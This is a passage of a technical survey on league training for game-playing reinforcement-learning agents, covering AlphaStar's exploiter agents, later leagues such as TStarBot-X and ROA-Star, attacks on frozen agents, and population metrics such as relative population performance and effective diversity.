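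The matrix tests the main agents on opponents they had practised against, because they trained against the league's past players, focusing on those they found hardest. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that the matrix is a heavily skewed sample of StarCraft II strategies. The first agents look as if they were built to lose, because later agents trained to beat them while they stayed frozen and could not respond. The clean triangle is good evidence that the main agents remembered how to beat their training opponents, but weaker evidence about opponents that were never in the league.

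### Separating strength from style

Counting treats each result as a plain win or loss. A more informative approach splits every result into a part that comes from general strength and a part that comes from how the two styles match up. Let *φ*(*v*, *w*) be agent *v*'s win rate against *w* minus 50 points, so that *φ*(*w*, *v*) = −*φ*(*v*, *w*). Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one:

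$$\phi(v,w) = \underbrace{f(v) - f(w)}_{\text{transitive}} + \underbrace{c(v,w)}_{\text{cyclic}}$$

Here *f* is a rating, and *c* averages to zero for every agent, so each agent's good match-ups cancel its bad ones. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that the rating is the agent's average result against the population. The paper applies the split to language-model training, where preferences between answers can also form cycles.

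In the worked example, averaging each row of the matrix (including the 50% on the diagonal) gives v1 a rating of −2.5, v2 −10, v3 +1.25 and v4 +11.25. Based on these ratings alone, v4 should beat v1 about 64% of the time, a margin of 13.75 points over 50%. It actually wins 35%, a margin of −15, so the cyclic part of that match-up is −28.75. The cyclic part accounts for 69% of the sum of squared margins across all six pairings, so the agents differ mostly in style, even though they improved at every step.

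In a purely transitive game, whichever agent does best against one opponent does best against all of them, so the choice of training opponent affects only the speed of learning. At the other extreme, Balduzzi and colleagues describe the disc game, in which agents are points on a disc and

$$\phi(v,w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

The best reply to any agent lies a quarter turn away, at the edge of the disc. Suppose training starts at the edge and finds the best reply each time. The second agent beats the first, the third beats the second, and the fourth beats the third. The best reply to the fourth is the first agent, which beats it, so training returns to where it started.

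The split between transitive and cyclic parts depends on which agents are in the population, because *f* is an average over that population. Near-copies of an agent skew the split, as they skew Elo ratings. The shares computed from a league's matrix apply to that league, and those of the game itself may be quite different.

### Games shaped like spinning tops

Bertrand and colleagues argue that real games lie on a spectrum between fully transitive and fully cyclic. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that a game's position on this spectrum also changes with skill. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the number of strategies of about the same strength that beat one another in cycles. The shape narrows towards the upper tip because few strategies are excellent, and towards the bottom because losing to everyone is also difficult. It is widest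 in the middle because there are many ways to play at a mediocre level.

If this is right, cycles in self-play should be most common in the middle of training and become rarer as agents get stronger. An agent that starts by imitating people, as AlphaStar did, would skip much of that middle stage.

Part of the argument is a proof that enormous cycles exist. The proof uses strategies that spend their opening moves signalling an identity number, then look up in a shared table whether to win or lose against the opponent they have identified, and play accordingly. If both players can signal *n* bits while either result is still possible, these strategies can reproduce any pattern of wins and losses among 2<sup>*n*</sup> players, including one giant cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, and StarCraft or Dota limited to ten minutes allows at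 least 36,000.

No sensible player would use such strategies, and the proof does not show that cycles become rarer near the top. The researchers tested that experimentally on eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards. For each game, they generated about 1,000 players from search programs of different depths, some of which tried to lose. To measure width, they found the Nash mixture of all the players, removed the players in it as the first layer, and repeated this with the rest until none were left. The layers were largest at middling strength in all eight games and in AlphaStar's league.

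They then simulated training on these players. Each population began with the weakest players, and at each step a new player that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations kept cycling through the same players. Above a critical size, which varied by game, training reached the strongest players in almost every experiment. No population was large enough in the disc game, while a single player was enough in a game that followed Elo exactly. These results support keeping a pool of past opponents, though nobody can work out the critical size for StarCraft in advance.

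Records of human games provide separate evidence. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same shape in human chess games, and reports that players tend to find it harder to raise their ratings at levels where cycles are common. *JiangJun* (2023) finds that cycles in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, are also strongest at middle ratings.

Some games do not fit the hypothesis. In Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of units among several fields, the layers keep growing as play improves, because a strong player has to be unpredictable across more and more arrangements. Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card version of poker, looks similar. Czarnecki and colleagues reply that theorists invented these games for study and that the hypothesis concerns games people play for enjoyment. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a game without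 the predicted shape may be excluded from it.

The way the researchers generated players may also have contributed to the shape. Many of the programs searched to a fixed depth and moved at random if the game went deeper. The researchers used 50 random seeds for each depth, so shallow searchers came in many varieties. But a program that could search to the end of the game played the same way whatever its seed, and the researchers removed duplicates. This would narrow the upper tip even in a game with many excellent strategies.

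AlphaStar's league is the weakest of the nine cases because, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge, its players came from training rather than from an even sample of strategies. They would have expected to see only the upper half of a spinning top, since no AlphaStar agent tried to lose. The contrast between 3,000,000 cycles and 200 fits the idea that main agents sit near the narrow tip and exploiters lower down. It also fits the simpler explanation that main agents trained to beat everyone, while exploiters were free to specialise.

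### Comparing separate training runs

All the checkpoints in one run share a history, so they may share habits that work only when they play one another. Games between agents from separate runs can expose these habits. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) repeated their training several times with different random seeds. Each run produced a player 1 and a player 2 that had learned together. The researchers then paired every player 1 with every player 2 and recorded each pair's combined reward, averaged over 100 episodes, in a "joint policy correlation matrix".

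Pairs that trained together are on the diagonal of this matrix, and pairs of strangers are everywhere else. If *D* is the average on the diagonal and *O* the average off it, the proportional loss from meeting a stranger is

$$R_- = \frac{D - O}{D}$$

One of the games was laser tag, in which agents move around a small map, see only part of it, and score by hitting each other twice with a beam. Each agent played both the agent it had trained with and agents from other training runs that differed only in the random seed. On the smallest map, the average reward fell 34.2%, from 30.44 for pairs that had trained together to 20.03 for pairs that had not. On the largest, it fell 71.7%, from 20.15 to 5.71.

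Other tasks showed almost no loss, with 0.3% in a game of collecting apples and 2.2% in one where both agents had to reach a destination. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because those tasks need little coordination. In laser tag, training each agent against a mixture of policies instead of a single partner cut the loss to 5.5% on the smallest map and 15.0% on the largest.

The formula does not carry over directly to StarCraft, where one player's win is the other's loss and their combined result never changes, but win rates can serve the same purpose. Suppose the newest agent from run A beats its own halfway checkpoint 90% of the time but run B's halfway checkpoint only 60%. Run B may just have been stronger at that stage. But if B's newest agent also beats its own halfway checkpoint 90% of the time and A's only 60%, a difference in strength can't explain both results, and each agent's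 advantage over its own checkpoint must come partly from familiarity. OpenAI's games between Rerun and the original OpenAI Five crossed two runs in this way, but the runs also differed in their training set-up.

The AlphaStar results come from a single full league, and there is some evidence that another might have turned out differently. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) built a small, Zerg-only version of the league that generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. In several repeated runs, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, either a rush with Zerglings, which are cheap and fast, or a push with sturdier units called Roaches. The agents in each league also used a narrow range of units overall. Han and colleagues suspect that the agents explored too little, which may be less of a problem at AlphaStar's scale. In leagues this small, a main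 agent that settled on one attack could show steady progress against its earlier versions despite having had little practice against the other attack.

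## What do exploiter agents find, and what do they miss?

DeepMind used AlphaStar's nine exploiters to look for attacks that the rest of the league did not use. The exploiters gave the main agents harder practice, and their results also served as an ongoing test, because an exploiter that starts winning has found a weakness.

### Three jobs in one league

All twelve agents began as copies of a network that imitated human players. Vinyals and colleagues then gave them different opponents and different rules for when to save a copy to the league and when to restart from the imitation network.

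In AlphaStar's league, main agents had to become good against every opponent. Main exploiters played against the current main agents, while league exploiters played against all past members of the league and looked for a strategy that none of them could handle. Exploiters didn't have to be hard to beat themselves, so they could rely on a single surprise to win a game.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
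|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Win rate that triggers a save | None | Over 70% against each of the three main agents | Over 70% against every player in the league |
| Timeout that triggers a save | Every 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps | After 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps | After 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps |
| Chance of restarting from the imitation network after a save | 0% | 100% | 25% |

Each agent trained on about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps took about eleven hours. At that rate, a main exploiter had a little under a day to go from imitating humans to beating the main agents. League exploiters usually had longer. They had a one-in-four chance of restarting after each save, so they trained for four periods on average before restarting, which took nearly two days if each period ran to its timeout.

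Restarting exploiters from the imitation networks keeps their attacks varied, since an exploiter that continued from its last success would probably repeat it. But each restarted exploiter begins much weaker than its target. On the public ladder, the imitation networks rated above 84% of human players, and the finished main agents rated above 99.8%.

The 70% rule is also strict because a main exploiter had to beat all three main agents, one for each race. An exploiter that easily beat the Zerg agent but failed against the Protoss agent did not qualify. The league still saved that exploiter at the timeout, and the main agents could learn from it, but a count of qualifying exploiters would have left out the weakness it found.

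### Giving rare attacks enough practice

An exploiter's discovery helps only if the main agents play against it often enough to learn a reply. AlphaStar's league arranged this with prioritised fictitious self-play. An agent that beats opponent *B* with probability *x<sub>B</sub>* draws *B* from the set of candidates *C* with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{c \in C} f(x_c)}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

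Suppose a main agent beats three frozen players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, and that *p* = 2. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90, so the agent meets the three players in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. With *p* = 1, the shares would be 7%, 36% and 57%.

The effect is larger in a big league. Suppose a main agent beats 99 old players 95% of the time and a single new exploiter only 30% of the time. If it played all opponents equally often, it would meet the exploiter in 1% of games, and raising its win rate against the exploiter to 95% would raise its mean win rate by only 0.65 percentage points. With *p* = 2, it meets the exploiter in about 66% of games. Vinyals and colleagues chose this weighting because exploits are strong but rare, and an agent that trains for its mean win rate can ignore them.

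An agent that loses every game learns little, so newly restarted exploiters would waste time by concentrating on the hardest opponents. The league instead chose their opponents using *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*), which favours those of about equal strength. In the three-player example, the shares become 18%, 50% and 32%. When a main exploiter was winning less than 20% of its games against the current main agents, it spent half its time playing earlier copies of them, chosen with this function.

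### What the exploiters added

DeepMind measured the value of the exploiters by training three small leagues, using the same reduced set-up as its comparison of self-play methods. Main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. (DeepMind also compared the three leagues as whole populations.)

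The main agent from AlphaStar's third league is rated 284 points above the one from the first. On AlphaStar's rating scale, that gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 67% in games between them. On the ordinary Elo scale, it would correspond to 84%.

The choice of test opponents may have favoured the third league. Of the 57 agents used for the ratings, 20 were early league exploiters from AlphaStar's full run. The third league's main agents had already trained against this general type of opponent, so some of the last 131 points may reflect familiarity with it.

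If DeepMind kept the same timeouts, each main exploiter also had time for only about two and a half attacks in these short runs. The experiment is good evidence that exploiters help early in the main agents' training, but it cannot show whether exploiters were still finding weaknesses a month later.

### Fewer wins as training went on

In the full 44-day run, the main exploiters did worse over time, while the main agents did better against validation agents kept out of training. Vinyals and colleagues took both as signs that the main agents were growing more robust. But a failed attack may only reflect a weak search, and the main exploiters' search had fixed limits while the main agents kept improving.

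After two days, a main agent had trained for about twice as many steps as a main exploiter ever would. By day 44, it had trained for almost 48 times as many. The main agent also kept learning while an exploiter trained against it, so a weakness the exploiter had just found could disappear. Training also penalized every agent for departing from the imitation network's choices, which made attacks unlike human play harder to discover.

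Beating one known opponent takes less skill than beating everyone, so an exploiter needs less training than its target. This makes some of these results less damaging than they sound. Han and colleagues note that AlphaStar's league exploiters kept getting stronger despite being restarted from the imitation network, which suggests that the network was a good enough starting point.

The decline shows that a one-day attack from a human-like start became less likely to succeed. That is progress, since beating the main agents now takes more effort. The decline doesn't show whether a longer or better-directed attack would also have failed, but several later leagues provide evidence on that.

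### Exploiters that failed against a weak target

To train TStarBot-X, Han and colleagues at Tencent first copied AlphaStar's league on a much smaller budget. An attack with as many steps as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days, so they shortened the attacks. The exploiters could then hardly catch up with the main agent, even early on, and the problem grew worse as training continued. The exploiters also started from a weaker imitation network. AlphaStar's had reached the ladder's Diamond tier, while Tencent's lost about half its games against players in Platinum, the tier below.

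The main agent in this league kept settling on a single early attack, so it had not become robust. Its exploiters failed because they started too far behind and had too little time. The same pattern in AlphaStar's league is therefore weak evidence of robustness on its own.

For the final version of TStarBot-X, Han and colleagues changed where the exploiters started. They tuned copies of the imitation network on six sets of human games, each built around one unit or plan, such as flying Mutalisks or a rush with workers. After each period, they also let a new exploiter build on earlier attacks by continuing from the older exploiter with the highest win rate against the main agent, among those winning 20% to 50% of their games. If no older exploiter was in that range, the new one started from an imitation network.

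They had also tried a simpler rule, which always continued from the most successful past exploiter. If the periods were too short, this rule filled the league with strong exploiters that used similar strategies, and the main agent's estimates of its chances of winning changed sharply.

The full run had one main agent and eight exploiters. It lasted 57 days and 25.7 million matches, and produced 583 agents, 452 of them exploiters. This time the exploiters kept up with the main agent throughout. On the last day, the main agent won more than half its games against every frozen player except a few of the newest exploiters.

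Those exceptions are useful because they show which attacks still worked. The exploiters' overall success is harder to interpret because many of them began a period close to even with the main agent and so stayed competitive partly by design. Their win rates therefore can't be compared with those of AlphaStar's exploiters as a measure of robustness.

TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against people. Its opponents were two players from the ladder's Master tier and two from Grandmaster, and one of the Grandmasters won the other game. That player said TStarBot-X was poor at handling several things at once. The conditions favoured the program. Every game was Zerg against Zerg on one map, both Masters specialised in other races, and TStarBot-X did not have to move a camera around the map as people do. No opponent played more than 13 games, which left little time to look for a weakness.

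### Telling exploiters where to look

AlphaStar's games on the ladder gave another reason to doubt how well its exploiters worked. Huang, Wu and colleagues note in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that Grandmaster players beat AlphaStar easily with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds gun turrets next to the opponent's base early in the game. DeepMind had trained one of its validation agents to use this attack. Either no exploiter in the league had learned the attack well, or the main agents had not found a reliable defense.

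Huang and colleagues, who also work at Tencent, suspected that free exploration had become too inefficient against strong agents. Their system, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a plan to follow. They took 193 strategies from human games, each described mainly by the first 20 units and buildings. For each one, they tracked how often the main agent won with it and how far the main agent strayed from it when told to follow it. At each restart, an exploiter took one of three forms:

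- In 30% of restarts, it began as a copy of the current main agent and practised one of the plans with which the main agent won most often. Its job was to find mistakes in how the main agent controlled its units.
- In 50%, it began from the imitation network and practised a plan that the main agent followed badly. Its job was to find strategies that the league had neglected.
- In the other 20%, it worked as in AlphaStar, with no plan.

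Exploiters were hard to train to follow unusual plans. AlphaStar rewarded its main agents for how closely they matched a target plan, but an exploiter trained with that reward could earn much of it by building the common units and skipping the crucial ones. ROA-Star stopped the reward at the exploiter's first mistake and added a training signal that pushed it towards the step it had missed.

Huang and colleagues tested both rewards on six unusual plans. With AlphaStar's reward, the exploiter never completed the last step. With the new reward, it completed that step in 50% to 80% of the games in which it had completed all the earlier steps. So at this budget, the older method could not learn some attacks, no matter how badly the main agent would have defended against them.

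To compare the leagues, the researchers rebuilt AlphaStar's league for one race and one map and ran it for ten days on the same hardware as ROA-Star. The rebuilt league's exploiters gradually lost their advantage over its main agent, as those in DeepMind's original league had. ROA-Star's main agent was stronger, but some of its exploiters were always evenly matched with it. If better-directed exploiters can match a stronger main agent, the original ones must have declined at least partly because they searched badly. However, an even match is weaker evidence of good search when an exploiter starts as a copy of the main agent, because the two are evenly matched from the first game, before the exploiter has found any weaknesses.

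The main agents' worst results are firmer evidence. Each played every agent from both leagues:

| After ten days | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Lowest win rate against any opponent | 1% | 44% |

An average of 70% had concealed an opponent that beat the rebuilt AlphaStar 99 times in 100.

Better exploiters explain only part of the improvement, because ROA-Star also learned to predict what the opponent was building out of sight and earned a reward for useful scouting. In five-day trials, Huang and colleagues compared each version's main agent by its lowest win rate against the others. This was 6% for the original design, 12% when the exploiters were given random plans, 21% when the plans were chosen as described above, and 50% when prediction and scouting were also added.

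After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three Protoss professionals, all on the map it had trained on. The players had time to study replays, and the researchers encouraged them to look for its weaknesses in different ways. Two of the three chose to be paid more for a win than for a loss. ROA-Star won 12–8 against Cyan and drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed. It also won three of five games against herO, then the second-ranked Protoss player in the world.

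Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals found no strategy that could continually beat ROA-Star. The order of the games casts some doubt on this, because ROA-Star led all three players early on and so must have lost most of the later games against the two who tied with it. Twenty games may have been too few to show how far that trend would have gone.

### Using the target's own forecasts

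Smaller leagues often leave out league exploiters. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes a league with a single exploiter that attacks only the newest main agent and restarts every generation. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2023) also omits league exploiters, to make training fast enough for game studios, which may change a game daily and can't wait weeks for new agents.

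Their idea is to use information that the league already has. Many agents contain a network that estimates how well the game will go for them, called a value function. An ordinary exploiter learns only at the end whether an attack worked. The Minimax Exploiter also gets a signal after each move, based on the target's own estimate of its prospects:

$$r' = r - \alpha\gamma \max_{a} Q_{\text{target}}(s', a)$$

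Here *r* is the usual reward for winning or losing, *s′* is the position after the move, and *Q*<sub>target</sub> is the target's estimate for each action *a* it could take next. The discount *γ* is just below 1, and *α* is the weight given to the estimate. The exploiter gets more reward for moves that lower the target's estimates. The researchers also shift the extra term so that it is never positive, which stops the exploiter from collecting reward by prolonging a game.

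Bairamian and colleagues tested Minimax Exploiters in *For Honor*, a sword-fighting game from Ubisoft. An exploiter counted as finished once it beat the frozen main agent in 85% of duels. Over 100 hours, the league with Minimax Exploiters finished 16 exploiters, while the league with ordinary exploiters finished 13. The best main agent from the Minimax Exploiter league then played 1,000 duels against the best main agent from each of three leagues that used other kinds of exploiter, and won 66% to 80% of the duels in each matchup. They report no games against people.

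In the AlphaStar paper, DeepMind treated a falling exploiter success rate as a good sign for the main agents. In *For Honor*, however, the league whose exploiters succeeded most often produced the strongest main agent, because each success gave that agent something new to learn. A falling success rate could therefore mean that a main agent has few weaknesses left, or that its league has stopped supplying the opponents it needs.

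The method is likely to miss the most valuable weaknesses, which are positions that the target wrongly rates as good, because the extra signal steers the exploiter away from them. In a Connect 4 test, an agent that learned only from the opponent's forecasts, which came from a search just three moves deep, ended up losing most of its games. Giving the same forecasts a small weight (*α* = 0.01) sped up learning, even though they were often wrong.

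### A league with fixed opponents

The 2026 drone-racing league trained its learner against a fixed pool of 20 policies and the learner's own past versions, with no exploiters that learned. Four of the 20 had trained alone, only for speed and with no awareness of rivals, and the other sixteen came from racers that had trained together in groups of four. The speed-only racers partly filled the role of exploiters by exposing the learner to reckless flying that its past versions lacked.

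*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares this league with training only against past versions. In about 64,000 simulated four-drone races, adding the pool cut the average lap from 5.06 to 4.96 seconds and raised the share of races completed. The policy also did better in races with more drones than in training, although it completed only 56% of eight-drone races.

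Against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, the policy completed all five one-against-one races, while Schaepper crashed after 53% of the course on average. In four races against three of the drones, Schaepper's best finish was second, after two drones had collided. But racing gives a human opponent few ways to exploit a policy, because a pilot who falls behind a faster drone can hardly interfere with it. A fixed pool of opponents can't produce new attacks either, so this kind of league has no ongoing test for weaknesses beyond those the pool already exposes.

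### Attacking a frozen agent

Training an attacker against a frozen agent removes two limits on a league's own exploiters, because the target stays fixed and the attacker can train until it stops improving. Researchers later used this method against finished Go programs. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used it against an agent for the fighting game *Street Fighter II* that had been trained in a league with AlphaStar's three types of agent.

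The main agent looked robust against opponents inside the league. In a payoff matrix from one stage of training, the current main agent on the left side of the screen had a high probability of beating every opponent on the right except the main agent there. The right side's main exploiter could beat all the earlier versions of the left main agent shown in the matrix, but not the current one. A developer who relied on the league's own exploiters would have concluded that training had fixed the weaknesses those exploiters had found.

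The researchers then froze the league's highest-rated agents and trained a new attacker against each. The attackers eventually won about 94% of their games, whichever side they attacked. They won 99% against an agent that had trained only against the game's built-in opponent, so league training had made its agents only slightly harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reprints the experiment, concludes that none of the training methods tested came close to an unexploitable strategy.

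Li and colleagues report that people could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as holding a defensive crouch and kicking low at the right moment.

These agents were much weaker than AlphaStar. The built-in opponent had a higher rating than the league's best agent on one side of the screen, and the league had no human games to learn from. The same attack might do far worse against a StarCraft agent that began by imitating people and then trained for 44 days. Vinyals and colleagues report no such attack on AlphaStar's final main agents, so its league results don't show how well those agents would have withstood one.

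## How can a whole population's strength and diversity be measured?

An exploiter's win rate measures how well one attack works against one agent. To find out whether exploiters improved the league, DeepMind had to compare whole leagues. Calculating a league's win rate requires first choosing which of its members will play.

### Relative population performance

Averaging every win rate between two leagues is simple, but it gives weak agents as much influence as strong ones. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi and colleagues let each league choose its players instead. Each side picks a mixture of its agents, which is a probability of sending out each one, and each mixture must be the best possible reply to the other. The expected result is the relative population performance, or RPP:

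$$\text{RPP}(A,B) = \sum_{i,j} p_i \, P_{ij} \, q_j$$

Here *P<sub>ij</sub>* is the win rate of A's agent *i* against B's agent *j*, and *p* and *q* are the two leagues' mixtures. Vinyals and colleagues used this scale for AlphaStar. A score of 50% means the leagues are equally strong.

Suppose that league A has two agents and league B has three:

| Win rate of row against column | B1 | B2 | B3 | Mean |
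|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 63% |
| A2 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 63% |

The RPP is 30%, although A is clearly the stronger league by the mean. B3 does better than B1 and B2 against both of A's agents, so B can play it every time. A's best reply is A2, which wins 30% of those games.

Now suppose A adds a specialist, A3, that beats B3 90% of the time but wins only 20% of its games against B1 and B2. The mean win rate falls from 63% to 57%, while the RPP rises to 55%. If A plays A2 in seven games out of twelve and A3 in the other five, it wins 55% of the time against any of B's agents.

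Adding an agent to a league can never lower that league's relative population performance (RPP), because the league's best mix of agents can exclude it. Adding an exact copy of an existing agent doesn't change RPP. In a game where a single rating per agent fully determines the expected results, RPP only compares the best agent in each league.

The result therefore depends on which agents count as members of the population. Balduzzi and colleagues used RPP to compare training methods in two games about dividing resources, Colonel Blotto and a related continuous game. Plain self-play came last in both when they counted only its final agent. When they counted every agent it had produced during training, it slightly outperformed two of the three other methods in Blotto but still came last in the other game.

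RPP also doesn't measure how well a league exploits poor play. For example, two leagues could each contain a rock player, a paper player and a scissors player, but the first league's players are so clumsy that paper beats rock only 60% of the time, while in the second paper always wins. Each league can guarantee a tie on average by mixing its three players evenly, so their RPP is 50%. But the second league would do much better against an opponent who always plays rock.

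### AlphaStar's three leagues

DeepMind calculated RPP for the three small Protoss leagues it had used to test the value of exploiters:

| League | Elo of the main agents | RPP of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The RPP figures differ far more than the Elo ratings do. On AlphaStar's rating scale, the first league's main agent should still win about a third of its games against the third league's. Yet an RPP of 6% means that the opposing population had a mixture of agents against which no member of the first league would win more than 6% of its games. A league without exploiters can evidently do well on average and still lose almost every game against a well-chosen mixture of opponents.

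The published chart does not identify the opposing population, so the absolute values are hard to interpret. That population can't have included every member of the third league, because the third league scored above 50%, which is impossible against a population that contains all of a league's own agents. If each league also faced a different population, the three values are not strictly comparable.

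RPP measures exploitability, as the chart's caption states, but only by the opponents included in the calculation. A strategy that neither league contains has no effect on the result.

The comparison also favours the larger leagues. Exploiters count as members, so using an exploiter where the main agent would lose can raise a league's RPP. People who played AlphaStar on the public ladder faced only main agents. The rise from 6% to 62% is strong evidence that exploiters widened the range of attacks in the league, but the Elo ratings better show how much the main agents improved.

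### The Nash mixture as a record of training

DeepMind also tracked the Nash mixture of the full league over the 44 days. This is the mix of players that no opponent in the league can beat on average, so its weights show which players still matter at each moment.

The four checkpoints in the earlier worked example show how such a record can reveal forgetting. While the league contains only v1, v2 and v3, the mixture is entirely v3, which beats the other two. When v4 is added, it beats v2 and v3 but loses 65% of its games against v1, and the mixture becomes 50% v1, 37.5% v3 and 12.5% v4. The sign of forgetting is that v1, the oldest checkpoint, has gone from no weight to half of it. If v4 had beaten every other checkpoint, it would have taken all the weight.

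In AlphaStar's league, recent players held most of the weight in the mixture throughout. For example, player 40 was in the mixture from its creation on day 20 until newer agents completely dominated it five days later. Vinyals and colleagues conclude that the latest strategies largely beat the earlier ones, without much forgetting or cycling. This fits the payoff matrix, where cycles among main agents were rare. The chart labels only the main agents by number, so it does not show how much weight the exploiters had.

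Nash weights can change abruptly when win rates barely change. If v4 beat v1 in 51% of games, the mixture would be entirely v4, but at 49% it would be 66% v1, 33% v4 and 2% v2. With 100 games per pairing, chance could easily produce that difference, so a single reappearance of an old player would be weak evidence of forgetting. The steady pattern in AlphaStar's league is more convincing, because noise would tend to bring old players back into the mixture if any were still close to the newest.

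None of these measures apply to strategies that the league never contained. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. In the earlier league without scissors, rock has no weight, so a developer might reasonably discard it. Once scissors is added, rock is the only member that beats it, and rock's weight rises to a third.

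### Seventeen held-out opponents

DeepMind tested the league's main agents against 17 validation agents that it had kept out of AlphaStar's training. Each validation agent followed a fixed strategy from a hand-picked list that included the cannon rush and early flying units. DeepMind trained these agents in a set-up with main agents but no exploiters. It then ran 160 games per match-up and counted how many of the validation strategies lost more than half their games.

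The published chart shows the main agents beating a growing share of the 17 validation strategies, but its caption describes the reverse, which must be a mistake. According to the caption, the chart shows the proportion of validation agents that *beat the main agents* in more than 80 of the 160 games, and this proportion rose steadily, which would mean that AlphaStar was getting worse. But the caption also calls the rise a sign of robustness, the chart's axis is labelled "Validation strategies beaten (%)", and the main text says that the main agents did better against the validation agents as training went on.

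Under this pass mark, a strategy that wins 79 of 160 games counts as beaten, just like one that wins none. If the two sides are even, the main agent passes about 47% of the time by luck. If its true win rate is 55%, it passes about 88% of the time. Each strategy is worth about six percentage points on the chart, so one lucky or unlucky match-up visibly changes the total.

The strategies described as "unseen" in the caption may have been less new to AlphaStar's main agents than the validation agents using them. The main agents had practised human build orders, so they may have both used and faced similar openings. A hand-picked list of strategies tests for weaknesses that its compilers thought of. Where the list doesn't specify how to play, the validation agents may share the main agents' habits because they learned through the same method.

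Lanctot and colleagues ran a comparable test with their 43 rock-paper-scissors bots, which did not come from the training process. An agent that trained against all 43 gained about 220 points per game. The researchers then trained agents against 33 bots and tested them on the other ten, and repeated this with 50 different splits. The gain fell to between 120 and 130 points. Much of what the agents had learned carried over to unfamiliar bots, but testing them only against familiar ones would have greatly overstated their gain.

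### Diversity of behaviour and diversity of results

A league with more varied members should leave fewer strategies untested, so it would help to measure variety directly. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) notes that the field has no consistent definition of diversity, and proposes one that combines what agents do with how they perform against different opponents.

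AlphaStar's published evidence is mostly about behaviour. Vinyals and colleagues charted how many of each unit the Protoss agents built during training. The exploiters switched rapidly between armies, and the main agents' choice of units also changed over the 44 days. This shows that the agents played differently, but agents with different armies may still beat and lose to the same opponents.

Balduzzi and colleagues count only results. They have no interest in agents that find new ways to lose, and they define the effective diversity of a population as

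$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i \, p_j \, \max(0, \phi_{ij})$$

where *p* is the population's Nash mixture and *φ<sub>ij</sub>* is agent *i*'s average result against agent *j*, from +1 if it always wins to −1 if it always loses. The formula draws two agents from the mixture and adds up the wins, ignoring the losses. For rock, paper and scissors, each with a weight of a third, *d* is 3 × 1/9, or about 0.33. A second copy of scissors leaves this unchanged, because the two copies share a single third. If each winner wins only 60% of its games, *d* drops to about 0.07.

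When one agent beats all the others, the Nash mixture contains only that agent and effective diversity is zero. A low score can mean either that a population contains an excellent player or that few strategies have been explored. The measure also depends on which opponents are present. For example, one StarCraft agent might use ground units and another flying units, and both might beat every opponent in a league where nobody builds anti-aircraft weapons. Their results are identical, so a measure based on results counts them as copies. A new opponent with anti-aircraft weapons would beat only the flying agent, but before that opponent appeared, only the agents' behaviour would show the difference between them.

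Balduzzi and colleagues also used effective diversity as a training goal. Their method trains each agent in the Nash mixture against the opponents it already beats or ties with, so that it builds on its strengths. In rock-paper-scissors, training agents against the opponents that beat them would instead make them more alike, since a rock that learns to do better against paper becomes more like scissors. The researchers say their method can fail by filling the population with specialists. If every agent has a weakness that only one narrow trick exploits, training can keep finding such tricks, which increases the measured diversity without making any agent good in general.

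### Do varied populations make better judges and better players?

Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) tested both possibilities in *Pick Your Battles*. They trained groups of four agents in nine arrangements that varied only who practised against whom. In some groups everyone played everyone, in others each agent played only itself, and in others the agents formed a circle and each trained against its neighbour. The main tests used Colonel Blotto and two continuous versions of rock-paper-scissors, one with three basic strategies and one with seven.

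In the rock-paper-scissors games, the researchers knew the ideal set of opponents, so they could check how accurate evaluations against other opponents were. They measured the RPP of 90 groups against this ideal set, a group with high effective diversity and a group with low effective diversity. Results against the high-diversity group were closer to the ideal result than those against the low-diversity group, and the difference was larger in the game with seven strategies. More diverse groups also tended to play better. However, the 90 groups were not a random sample, because the researchers had trained 15 for each arrangement and kept the ten most diverse.

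They then trained five groups of agents in StarCraft II. The agents used the AlphaStar network but played only Protoss on one map, and the groups included no checkpoints or exploiters. They tested the groups against simple agents that followed set strategies and were modelled on AlphaStar's validation agents.

| Who trained against whom | Best agent's average win rate | Share of unit types built | Diversity score |
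|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone against everyone | 47% | 89% | 39% |
| A circle, plus one agent that plays everyone | 46% | 74% | 29% |
| A circle | 30% | 74% | 12% |
| Agents in the Nash mixture against those they beat, the rest against themselves | 43% | 63% | 3% |
| Each agent against itself | 44% | 53% | 0% |

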